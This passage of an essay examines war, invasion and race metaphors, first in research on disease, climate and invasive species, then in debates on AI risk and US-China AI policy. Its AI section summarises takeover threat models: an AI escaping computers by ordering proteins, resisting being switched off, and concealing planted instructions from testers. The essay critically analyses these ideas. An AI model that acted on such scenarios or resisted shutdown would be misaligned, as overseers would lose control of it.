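- **United States, July 2020 (430 people):** fear was the same in both groups, at 73 out of 100. "Struggle" readers rated selective curfews at 7.43 out of 9 and "war" readers at 6.85, an effect size of about 0.3 in the direction that nobody had predicted.

In the first American experiment, the difference in perceived spread came from Republicans, who rated it 77 out of 100 after reading "battle" and 88 after reading "struggle". The two psychologists suggest that many Republicans already thought the news was overdramatic and that military language may have confirmed that view.

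They also propose a reason why "struggle" did better. In follow-up surveys, 437 Germans and Americans associated "war" more with the government's responsibility and "struggle" more with their own. A reader who hears that the state is at war may feel excused from doing much. This fits the result on social distancing but fits the one on curfews badly, because governments impose curfews and "war" readers should have liked them more. American participants did think that "struggle" suited restrictions on public life, which helps a little to explain the curfew result.

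Roberts and Bolognesi found the opposite for military language in Britain in March 2021. They rewrote the Addison crime report to give the city more than 3,000 cases of COVID-19, and had 140 people read about either Addison's "battle" or its "journey". Battle readers reported more negative feelings, with an effect size of 0.475. Asked for one idea to stop the virus, they also leaned more towards severe measures, such as lockdowns and policing, while journey readers leaned towards advice, such as not mixing with others. The metaphors made no difference to how hopeful, accepting or responsible people expected Addison's residents to feel.

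These results disagree less than they seem to, because each team compared military language with a different alternative. Military words led people to propose harsher measures than the gentle "journey" did, made little difference compared with plain text, and had less effect than the grim "struggle" in America. The choice of comparison can change the result. Roberts and Bolognesi describe an earlier study in which people who read a metaphor of change, such as "flatten the curve", were more willing to follow health advice than people who read a military one. When the researchers repeated the study with a control group, the difference did not reappear.

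### A war or a race against climate change

In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave readers one of three versions of a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The versions described the efforts as a "war" against climate change, as a "race" against it, or simply as dealing with the "issue". Readers of the war version saw more urgency and more risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to conserve. This was true whether the article stressed emission targets for the near or distant future.

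Responses to the plain version, which used "issue", mostly fell between responses to the "war" and "race" versions, so changing "issue" to "war" should shift opinion less than the gap between the two metaphors suggests. In arguments about AI, "race" usually means a contest with a rival country, which could easily affect people differently. The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did.

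The climate result is hard to reconcile with the one on cancer. Enemy language is supposed to discourage self-restraint, but war language encouraged people to conserve energy, which is a kind of self-restraint. One possible reason is that people associate war with civilians saving fuel and food for a common cause, whereas someone who eats less red meat to avoid cancer is mainly protecting themselves. That is a guess, and one of the two findings may instead be wrong.

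### Plants that invade

Ecologists have written about invaders at least since Charles Elton's *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), which opens by comparing "ecological explosions" to the threat of nuclear war. Some later writers have suggested that Britain's fear of a German invasion partly shaped Elton's view of foreign species. Land managers now routinely speak of targets, beachheads and eradication.

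Larson (2005), in *The war of the roses*, argues that biologists should give up war language. His title refers to the rambler rose. Gardeners brought it to eastern North America in the nineteenth century, and people later planted it along highways and to hold soil in place. It is now a serious pest. Larson asks whether a plant with that history is really an enemy.

Larson's main objection is that a war needs two sides, and people are on both. Tamarisk took over riverbanks in the American southwest after engineers built dams that changed how the rivers flowed, and fire ants thrive on ground that bulldozers have cleared. Calling the plant or the ant the attacker leaves out the dam and the bulldozer, just as talk of an "invasion" in Milford left out the packing plants. Larson also thinks the war can't be won. Some introduced species have interbred with native ones, and some of the insects and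 other agents that managers released against pests have become pests themselves. The tricolored blackbird, a declining species, now nests in thickets of introduced Himalayan blackberry.

Larson also warns of a boomerang effect and of "crying wolf", since people who hear that every foreign species is a deadly enemy may stop listening. Words like "alien" and "invader" remind many people of hostility to immigrants. Leland Yee, a San Francisco official, asked how many of the city's people were themselves "invasive exotics" who had put down roots there. Larson adds that the public may stop trusting the objectivity of scientists who use military language.

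He gives examples of conflict, but they don't show that the language caused it. In 1997 California announced that it would poison a reservoir to kill invasive pike, and people in the nearby town of Portola were furious. They got their water from that reservoir, and would surely have objected to the poison whatever words the state had used for the fish.

The argument for keeping the language is that it draws attention to species most people never notice, and Larson concedes that it may have done so. Defenders can also say that the boundary it draws is often the right place to act, because keeping a species out is easier than removing it once it has spread. Larson wants more prevention too, but he would encourage it by reminding people of their own part in spreading these species. He suggests calling them our "symbionts", species that live alongside us, or talking about the health of ecosystems,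 though he acknowledges that people also talk about disease in military terms.

People who work on weeds and introduced species still argue about war language. *They don't know they are weeds*, an article from UC Weed Science at the University of California, discusses whether adversarial jargon shapes how weed managers think. Lower and Sturtevant (2021), writing for a Great Lakes programme on introduced species, advise communicators to avoid military and nativist metaphors.

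Both sides assume that the word "invasion" affects the public. Nay and Brunson, in *A War of Words* (2013), tested that assumption with a survey about conifers spreading into grassland and sagebrush in the Rocky Mountains. They mailed it to 2,000 households and got 510 usable replies. Each cover letter called the change conifer "invasion", "expansion" or "encroachment", with the word assigned at random.

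The word made no significant difference to how threatening people found the trees, whether they accepted controlled fires or chainsaws, or which of four landscape photographs they liked. The average threat rating for Douglas-fir was between 1.60 and 1.72 in all three groups, on a scale from 0 to 4. The most popular photograph was the one with the most trees, the outcome the managers were trying to prevent.

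Answers did differ on one question, about removing trees in general. On a scale from −4 to +4, people who read "invasion" rated it 1.54, those who read "encroachment" 1.11 and those who read "expansion" 0.72. The gap between "invasion" and "expansion" was statistically significant, and the order is what we would expect if the metaphor influenced opinion. But the survey compared the three words on about ten questions, and that many comparisons will often produce one significant result by chance. The respondents, whose average age was 58, may also have had settled views about the trees around them.

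### Why war metaphors are everywhere, and when they backfire

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, give two reasons why people call so many things wars. Almost everyone knows what a war involves, including sides, strategy, casualties, victory and defeat, so a speaker can use it to frame nearly any difficult problem in a few words. Talk of war also feels urgent and unpleasant, which gets attention and can move people to act.

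War metaphors can also do harm, through both the ideas they bring to mind and the alarm they cause. Wars can end in surrender, which may be why some people who read about cancer in these terms became more fatalistic. Wars also involve soldiers who lose, which may be why some readers expected a patient to feel guilty. Alarm without advice can make people withdraw, and Hauser and Schwarz note that slogans about fighting cancer rarely tell people how to lower their own risk. Flusberg and colleagues reject any general verdict for or against war metaphors because the effect depends on the context.

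Their account is sensible but hard to prove wrong, since almost any result fits a theory that says the effect of war language depends on conditions. It would be more useful if it named those conditions in advance. The experiments suggest one, whether the wanted action looks like attack or defence. Vaccination, sunscreen and strict lockdowns meet this condition, eating less meat does not, and saving energy is hard to classify.

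Fatigue is the least studied cost. Larson warns about crying wolf, but a study in which people read a text once can't test that warning. Hauser and Schwarz suggest that a worn-out metaphor might stop working because readers who already think of a problem as a war learn nothing new from hearing the word again. By June 2020 Italians had been hearing about the war on the virus for three months, so people who read the plain texts may already have had the metaphor in mind.

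### Danger and support, side by side

| Threat | Words compared | Sense of danger | Action that people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, both papers by Hauser and Schwarz | Enemy or battle, against plain text or "journey" | Treatment seemed harder | Less willing to limit risky habits, no quicker to see a doctor |
| COVID-19 in Italy, Panzeri and colleagues | War, against plain text | Not compared | No reliable difference |
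| COVID-19 in Germany, Schnepf and Christmann | War, against "struggle" | No difference | No overall difference |
| COVID-19 in America, Schnepf and Christmann | Battle or war, against "struggle" | Same fear, but the virus seemed to spread more slowly | Less support for some restrictions |
| COVID-19 in Britain, Roberts and Bolognesi | Battle, against "journey" | More negative feelings | Harsher measures |
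| Climate change, Flusberg and colleagues | War, against "race" or plain text | More urgency and risk than with "race" | More willing to conserve than with "race" |
| Spreading conifers, *A War of Words* | Invasion, against "expansion" or "encroachment" | No difference | More acceptance of removing trees, none for particular methods |

Military words mostly raised the sense of danger when the alternative was a milder metaphor, such as a journey or a race. The pooled research suggests that a metaphor should change beliefs more than policy preferences, but these studies offer little support for this. In Britain and in the climate experiment, alarm and support for action rose together. In America both were higher with "struggle". In the conifer study, support rose a little and the sense of threat did not. The two moved in opposite directions only for cancer, where readers in one set of experiments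 expected a harder illness and readers in another were less inclined to prevent it.

Disease, climate change and invasive species give people no opponent to punish, but international trade does. In a 2000 experiment that Schnepf and Christmann cite, people who read about trade as a "war" supported tariffs more than people who read about it as a "two-way street". Unlike a diet, a tariff is imposed on someone else.

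## AI described as the arrival of an alien species

People who warn about advanced AI describe it as an opponent that can plan, unlike tumours and juniper trees. To explain the danger, some compare AI to visitors from another planet or to foreigners crossing a border. Three well-known comparisons come from a computer scientist, a campaigner and a historian, who each want a different policy.

### A message from space

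Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In November 2013 he gave a talk to mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls offering them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, superior aliens visit, or someone invents superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help people avoid catastrophes and achieve the other good things on the list, if they are possible.

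Russell then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had announced they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. There would be worse than pandemonium, he said, yet the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". For a later talk he rewrote the scene as two emails. The aliens write "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years" and get an out-of-office reply from humanity's United Nations address. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 version he published with the physicists Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking, humanity promises to "leave the lights on". The four scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

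Russell's aliens are outsiders who will enter a world that belongs to all of humanity, but they state no hostile purpose, and he doesn't suggest fighting them or keeping them out. He is making fun of people who ignore a warning, so the obvious response is to prepare. He also says that AI differs from the aliens because it is much more likely to come and is "something over which we have some say".

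Russell talked of pandemonium, but his first remedies were mild. He proposed a different way of building AI, which Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* summarises as giving up on putting our goals into computers and programming them to work out those goals by watching us. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, read Russell as saying that there was plenty of time and that only a few people needed to look into the problem. Russell himself guessed that superintelligence was about eighty years away. The alien comparison implies a stronger response, since nobody would leave the matter to a few researchers if aliens really had written to the United Nations.

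He has since called for more restrictions on AI developers. In March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and he joked that "humanity returned to the office". Later that year he told Henshall, a reporter for *TIME*, that general-purpose AI now seemed likely to arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. According to Fortune (2023), he wanted governments to ban systems that copy themselves or hack into other people's computers, remove any that do from the market and fine their developers 10% of annual revenue. In January 2026, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies should have to prove their AI is safe and benefits people, though he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

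### A civilisation inside the computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thought the pause letter asked for far too little. On 29 March 2023 he published an essay in TIME calling for a complete shutdown. He told readers to picture "an entire alien civilization" that thinks millions of times faster than people and sees them as very stupid and very slow, rather than a bookish machine that sends nasty emails.

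Yudkowsky's aliens are "initially confined to computers" that people own, so the danger he describes is closer to an escape than to an invasion from outside. He suggests that an AI could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so build itself a physical presence.

The imagined AI he calls "hostile" would harm people without malice. In his description, it neither loves nor hates them and has another use for the atoms they are made of.

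Yudkowsky also argues that people could not defend themselves against such an AI. He compares a war against it to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. His aliens are like H. G. Wells's Martians in that no army could stop them. All his recommendations are therefore for action before the AI exists. He wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wants governments to shut down the large clusters of specialised chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use, lowering the cap as methods improve.

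Since nobody can fight the aliens, Yudkowsky's plan uses force only against people who might build them. If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, he writes, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Israel did something similar in 1981 when it bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq, and no war between the two countries followed. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and some of the countries that might refuse to stop building AI have them. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely one thinks it is that AI will kill everyone, which the alien comparison doesn't establish. Someone as sure of this danger as Yudkowsky would prefer almost any alternative, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten might reasonably fear the airstrike more.

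At the same time, he asks governments not to treat anything about AI as a conflict between nations. The "we" he describes as threatened includes the Chinese as much as the Americans, which is unusual for invasion language.

### Immigrants and mercenaries

The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI as a foreigner rather than an alien when he spoke to political and business leaders in Davos on 20 January 2026, in the World Economic Forum session *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He started from the premise that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent, like a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

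Harari said every country would soon face an immigration crisis. The immigrants would be "millions of AIs" that write love poems and lie better than people do, and travel at the speed of light without visas. They would bring benefits, including AI doctors, teachers and even border guards to stop illegal human immigrants. But people who worry about human immigrants say they take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari was "not sure that's true of all human immigrants" but was certain it would be true of AI. He expected the AIs to be loyal to a company or government across the ocean, most probably in China or the United States. He also accused the United States of urging other countries to close their borders to people while opening them wide to American AI.

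His immigrants are outsiders who cross national borders and threaten each country's sense of "we" separately. They don't come to conquer anyone. The threat he describes comes instead from their divided loyalty.

Harari wants countries to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons. According to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026), he pointed out that countries have already recognised corporations, rivers and even gods as legal persons. He asked what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs too, and those AIs began to run companies. Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026) describes the stakes as a shift of accountability away from people and institutions. Refusing to recognise AIs as persons would limit what they may do in courts, markets and churches, but would not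 stop anyone from building them. Harari clearly leaned towards refusing, and warned that in ten years it would be too late to choose. When the moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, asked him what boundaries he would like to see, he talked about the power of words and did not name any boundaries.

Later in the session Harari told the traditional story of how the Anglo-Saxons took Britain. Vortigern, the king of the Britons, was losing a war against the Picts and the Scots, so he hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They beat his enemies, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. Harari said that people understand that a human mercenary has a mind of his own and may rebel, but that leaders who want AI to fight their wars don't consider that it could take power from them. The story is doubtful as history, but it is a better comparison for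 AI than immigrants are, because Vortigern sent for the soldiers, paid them and depended on them, and they were strong enough to defeat his enemies and then take his country.

| | Russell's message | Yudkowsky's civilisation | Harari's immigrants | Harari's mercenaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Superior aliens | Fast-thinking aliens made of software | AIs made abroad | Hired soldiers |
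| Boundary | The Earth | The computers, from which they escape | National borders, which don't stop them | The coast, which they cross by invitation |
| Hostile purpose | None stated | Indifference with deadly effects | Loyalty to a foreign company or state | Formed after they arrive |
| Threatened "we" | Humanity | Humanity | Each country | The king and his people |
| Remedy | Prepare, then make builders prove safety | Stop building everywhere | Decide whether AIs may be legal persons | Think before hiring |

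### The argument without the aliens

Defenders of the alien comparison say that it illustrates an argument that does not depend on it. They argue that anything much more capable than people and with aims of its own is dangerous, whether it comes from another star or is built by people. MIRI makes the fullest version of this case in its current statement, *The Problem* (2024).

MIRI starts by saying it sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level, because computers have usually gone far past people soon after matching them. In the board game Go, a program called AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to beating every human player in three days. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. This nation would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week, though MIRI concedes that slow physical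 experiments would hold it back. The description resembles Yudkowsky's alien civilisation, but MIRI does not use the word "alien" in it.

MIRI says that long, difficult tasks require a system that keeps steering towards a result whatever gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does. MIRI doesn't claim that such a system will have feelings or desires, but anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal would be an obstacle to it. Money, computers and influence would help with almost any goal, so people and the AI would end up competing for them.

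MIRI argues that an AI's goals will probably be wrong because developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it. They choose a procedure that adjusts an enormous network until its answers score well, and nobody can tell from the result what the network's goals are. Good behaviour in training may reflect the intended goal or something else that produced the same answers. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who ate nutritious food but left them with a taste for sugar that now makes them ill.

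If all this is right, an AI could cause human extinction without hating people, just as builders clear a site without having anything against the crabgrass. MIRI says it is enough for the AI to behave like "a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life" and to be much smarter than we are.

The defenders are right that the argument is more than imagery, because it does not depend on where the AI comes from. It is also stronger than the case for most invasion scares, because it relies on a claim about how goal-seeking systems behave instead of on hostile purpose, the feature scaremongers have most often invented. MIRI even lists overreliance on analogies among the common mistakes in thinking about AI, because it considers an intelligent machine to be something new.

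The step about wrong goals is the weakest, and MIRI itself relies on analogies to support it. Besides the taste for sugar, it uses the example of a tiger trained not to eat its keeper. It also cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions and the model concealed them from its testers. The experiment shows that an AI can hide an aim, but not that ordinary training will give it a dangerous one, because the researchers planted the instructions. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, told the *Financial Times* that he would give governments a figure of 10% over twenty years, though he has also said that he thinks the risk is above 50%. People who accept the general form of the argument can evidently disagree widely about how likely each step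 is.

The words "species" and "civilisation" may also lead readers to assume that AI systems share interests and can act together. Ten thousand copies of an AI system, each doing a different customer's accounts, need not do either. MIRI's argument does not depend on this assumption, because it requires only one system with the wrong goal and the means to run more copies of itself.

### Built at home by companies with addresses

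The most common objection is that AI is built here rather than arriving from elsewhere. Quartz (2018) observed that people had stopped worrying about aliens and now feared "the technology we're building on our own turf". A powerful AI is developed in a data centre that a company has paid for, with staff, investors and a planning permit, so there is no border at which to stop it. Russell's aliens also choose when they arrive, whereas the date for superintelligence depends on how much money companies spend and what governments let them do.

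Writers who acknowledge that people made AI often still describe it as an alien invasion. In *The alien invasion of our own making*, Krattenmaker (2026) wrote in October that "We created the aliens ourselves" and that we were now letting them take over "without a fight". This still presents AI as an enemy to fight, but if we create these systems, we have better options, such as not creating any more.

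Another objection is that people will have chances to influence AI that they would never get with an alien civilisation. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post, calls the analogy flawed for this reason. The post also lists reasons to fear an alien invasion, based on how humans have treated other species. Some of these dangers carry over easily to AI, such as the destruction of habitats for resources or deaths caused by indifference. Alien germs and sadistic aliens do not, and the post considers sadistic aliens unlikely anyway.

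MIRI replies that developers can shape an AI's behaviour without shaping its goals. It accepts that training makes today's systems obliging but says this changes only the surface. The two sides disagree about how deep the effects of training go and whether they will last once an AI is clever enough to notice when its behaviour matters. An alien that had already grown up elsewhere would be beyond any training, so the comparison builds in the pessimists' answer to the question most in need of argument. Still, it is a fair correction for anyone who assumes that engineers must understand what they built.

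Describing AI as an alien species can also hide who is responsible for it. Aliens and immigrants "arrive", and saying that AI "arrives" leaves out the company that built it. If AI harms someone, readers who think of it as an invader may blame the machine and forget its makers. A company might even welcome this, since warnings about a mysterious new species are less awkward for it than questions about how much it spends on testing.

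Russell, Yudkowsky and MIRI can answer that they constantly blame the companies. MIRI writes that the industry's safety work often seems to be a "fig leaf to ward off regulation", and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligence ten months after announcing it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Russell criticised companies and governments for developing systems that could overpower their creators and leave civilisation as "collateral damage". This war metaphor is useful because collateral damage is unintended harm caused by somebody who can be held to account. This answer is good enough for people who read the whole argument, but less so for those who hear only that aliens are coming.

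Harari's comparison of AI to immigrants is a problem because "immigrant" already refers to people. To make his audience fear AI, he repeated three standard complaints about human immigrants. His only qualification was to doubt that the complaints were true of all immigrants, which leaves open that they are true of many. The human immigrants he described came in fragile boats or crossed borders at night. His talk could make listeners more worried about AI without making them any kinder to these people.

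In his defence, Harari said that human immigrants bring benefits, and he mocked a policy of shutting out people while letting in software. Listeners who already fear foreigners might also take a warning about AI more seriously if it uses terms they know. But the tweets that Mendelsohn and Budak studied suggest that people who use a hostile image for their own purposes may help to spread it. Harari also didn't need the image, because an AI service from abroad is an import. A country has good reason to ask who can change how the service behaves and who collects its data, and it can refuse to license a product without insulting anybody.

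### When the outsider is invited

All three comparisons treat people as hosts. Vortigern sent for the mercenaries, and the governments in Harari's comparison open their markets to foreign AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke of "summoning an alien species", which implies that the species would not come unless people called it.

People facing an uninvited invader can only defend themselves, flee or surrender, but they can prevent an arrival that depends on their invitation. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, saw this choice in Stephen Hawking's warnings. Hawking feared that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us, and he also feared advanced AI. Livio wrote that, taken seriously, the two warnings could imply that we should neither look for aliens nor try to build superior machines. Aliens might come even if nobody looked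 for them, but superior machines can't exist unless someone builds them, so not building them is a more reliable protection than silence is against aliens.

MIRI, whose slogan is "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", argues against building superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it would not destroy us. A former British defence secretary takes a similar position in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. The article ties Britain's "AI sovereignty" to prohibiting superintelligence.

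A host can also set terms, as in Russell's requirement that companies prove their systems safe. This is similar to refusing altogether. MIRI's ban is formally a condition too, since it would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and Russell's requirement would work as a ban until someone could meet it. They differ mainly over how soon anyone could meet such a test, and MIRI thinks the work may take several generations of researchers.

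Refusing or setting terms still requires a boundary, but a different one from the border in an invasion story. MIRI wants governments to build what it calls an "off switch", the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects. In MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, governments would identify the developers, track the chips and allow advanced work only in a limited number of monitored places. Inspectors would check on builders and hardware in data centres rather than watch a coast for invaders. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports the off switch but somewhat disagrees with a long halt. Someone can accept most of MIRI's argument and still want only the ability to stop AI projects.

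The comparison can lead to different conclusions if the aliens mean no harm. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in The Common Reader's *A simple question about space aliens*, asked which of your decisions would change if "non-hostile but highly disruptive aliens" were due within ten years. His version keeps the outsider, the arrival and the short notice but removes the hostility. People would then probably think about careers and savings before bans. The proposed remedy seems to depend less on the alien image than on what the speaker expects the aliens to do.

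The invitation also creates a problem that Vortigern did not have, because many countries could issue it. If one country decides not to build a superintelligence, another still can, and if MIRI is right, the result would kill people in both. MIRI therefore says that a halt by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. Yudkowsky and MIRI insist that the other country is not the enemy, but a government that doubts its rival will stop may find that hard to believe.

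## AI described as a race against a rival country

American politicians describe AI development as a race, usually against China. In this frame the outsider is a foreign state, and AI is its weapon or the prize. A government that doubts its rival will stop building AI has a reason to build faster itself. People who think of AI as something China must not get first will therefore want America to have more of it, whereas people who think of it as an alien mind will want to stop it or set terms for it.

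### How the race became official policy

China's government announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By June 2018 the idea of an AI race was familiar enough that the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used it in a survey question that began "Leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". Their report on the results, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, cites an early warning that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between China and the United States. In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

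Under Donald Trump the race became the main theme of AI policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has the main title "Winning the Race". Its introduction, quoted in The Hill, describes a race for "global dominance" that America must win as it won the space race. Trump called the competition with China "a fight that will define the 21st century" at the plan's launch, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

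The plan names no finish line, whereas in the space race everyone could see who reached the Moon first. The plan's stated prize is the power to set global standards, along with economic and military benefits. A country can lose these at any time, so America can be ahead but can never win and slow down.

The plan has more than 90 recommendations in three parts. The first part, on innovation, starts with removing "red tape". The second covers data centres and electricity. The third covers selling American AI to allies while denying advanced technology to adversaries, and proposes stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

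### State laws as a handicap

In December 2025 Trump applied the same reasoning to the American states. His executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and says American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. The order aims at pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state law. CFR, a foreign policy institute, counted more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, some requiring only disclosure and others halting new data centres.

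A president can't repeal a state law by decree, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

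The order complains that state laws differ from one another, can force "ideological bias" into AI models, and sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders. Trump could have made all three complaints even if China had no AI industry. Describing AI as a race with China makes them urgent and turns an old American argument about federal power into a matter of national security.

Congress had already refused twice to include pre-emption of state AI laws in larger bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a new attempt in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move to pre-empt state laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group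 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The race with China also led to a weaker federal safety measure. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order on the cybersecurity risks of new AI models, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he signed a version under which companies can volunteer their models for government testing 30 days before release, instead of 90. Sheehan (2026) recounts these events in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* and predicts that opponents will use the same argument against any stronger rule.

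### Keeping the rival back

Chip controls follow from the idea of a race, since a country can also get ahead by slowing its rival down. But people who want America to win the race disagree about them. On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. Critics called this arming the rival. Supporters replied that China would otherwise make its own chips, and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones.

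The dispute over distillation is about a different kind of leak. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, for example by sending millions of questions to a leading American model and training on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

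On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published the details in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to how the companies got access, for example through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide users' locations and so get round the American companies' geographic restrictions and terms of use.

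The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information and "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that copiers learn less. If a company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer could get worse answers without knowing it.

The advisory presents some of its evidence carelessly. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, but the agencies don't say so. The mistake doesn't refute the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had also made, but it is a reason to ask for the underlying records.

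China replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that distillation is common practice, that American companies do it too, and that the United States wants "technological hegemony". The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. At the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference on 9 September 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning called the allegations false and asked for more cooperation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates an earlier reply about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils.

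### Which features of an invasion frame are present

A race, unlike an invasion, has no border to cross and need not involve hostility, because each runner may simply want to win. American officials make the AI race sound more like an invasion when they speak of "adversaries", "malicious" copying or a "fight".

| | Action Plan and December order | Distillation advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Foreign rivals, above all China | Six Chinese companies |
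| Boundary | Export controls on chips | Restrictions on who may use American models |
| Hostile purpose | Implied by "adversaries" | Yes, "malicious" |
| Threatened "we" | America and its allies | American companies and America's lead |
| Remedy | Build faster, cut rules, restrict the rival | Detect, block and mislead the copiers |

Chip controls and account checks keep American technology in, unlike the border in an invasion story, which keeps foreigners out. Warnings about a rival country and warnings about an alien mind can still lead to the same policy, such as chip tracking. Yudkowsky wants tracking to stop everyone from building a superintelligence, and an official who sees AI as a race could want it to stop only China.

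### The case for the race frame

Defenders of the frame can say that the contest exists, unlike Le Queux's 5,000 spies. China has a national plan, strong researchers and large companies, and both governments say they want to lead. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the Trump administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

The military stakes are also real, since armies already use AI in war. Sheehan, who does not support using the race as an argument against rules, describes the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as extraordinary. A country that had such a model well before its rival could find weaknesses in the rival's networks or repair its own. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that Chinese methods of stealing and subverting American AI tend to escalate and could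 eventually draw heavily on China's security services.

Defenders also argue that an American law can make American models safer but does nothing about a dangerous model built in Shanghai, and may leave America with weaker tools for dealing with one. Anyone who dislikes China's political controls on AI also has a reason to want other countries to use American models. China's 2023 rules require public AI models to give "correct" answers to at least 90% of test questions on sensitive subjects, including subversion of the state.

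These are good reasons to care who leads, but they don't show that a particular safety test or state law would make America lose its lead. The December order contains no estimate of how long any state law delays a developer.

### The case against it

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, describes how officials and AI companies in both America and China use national security to argue for weaker regulation. For example, it cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said America would beat China by outracing it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". If each government treats the other's progress as a reason to drop its own rules, both end up with less safe AI and neither gains a lead.

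Some of the people who promote the frame profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which Scale AI, a company that sells to AI developers and the military, called for America to win the "AI War". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove exaggeration, however. The arms maker H. H. Mulliner had a similar interest in 1909, and his warning about Krupp's factory was accurate.

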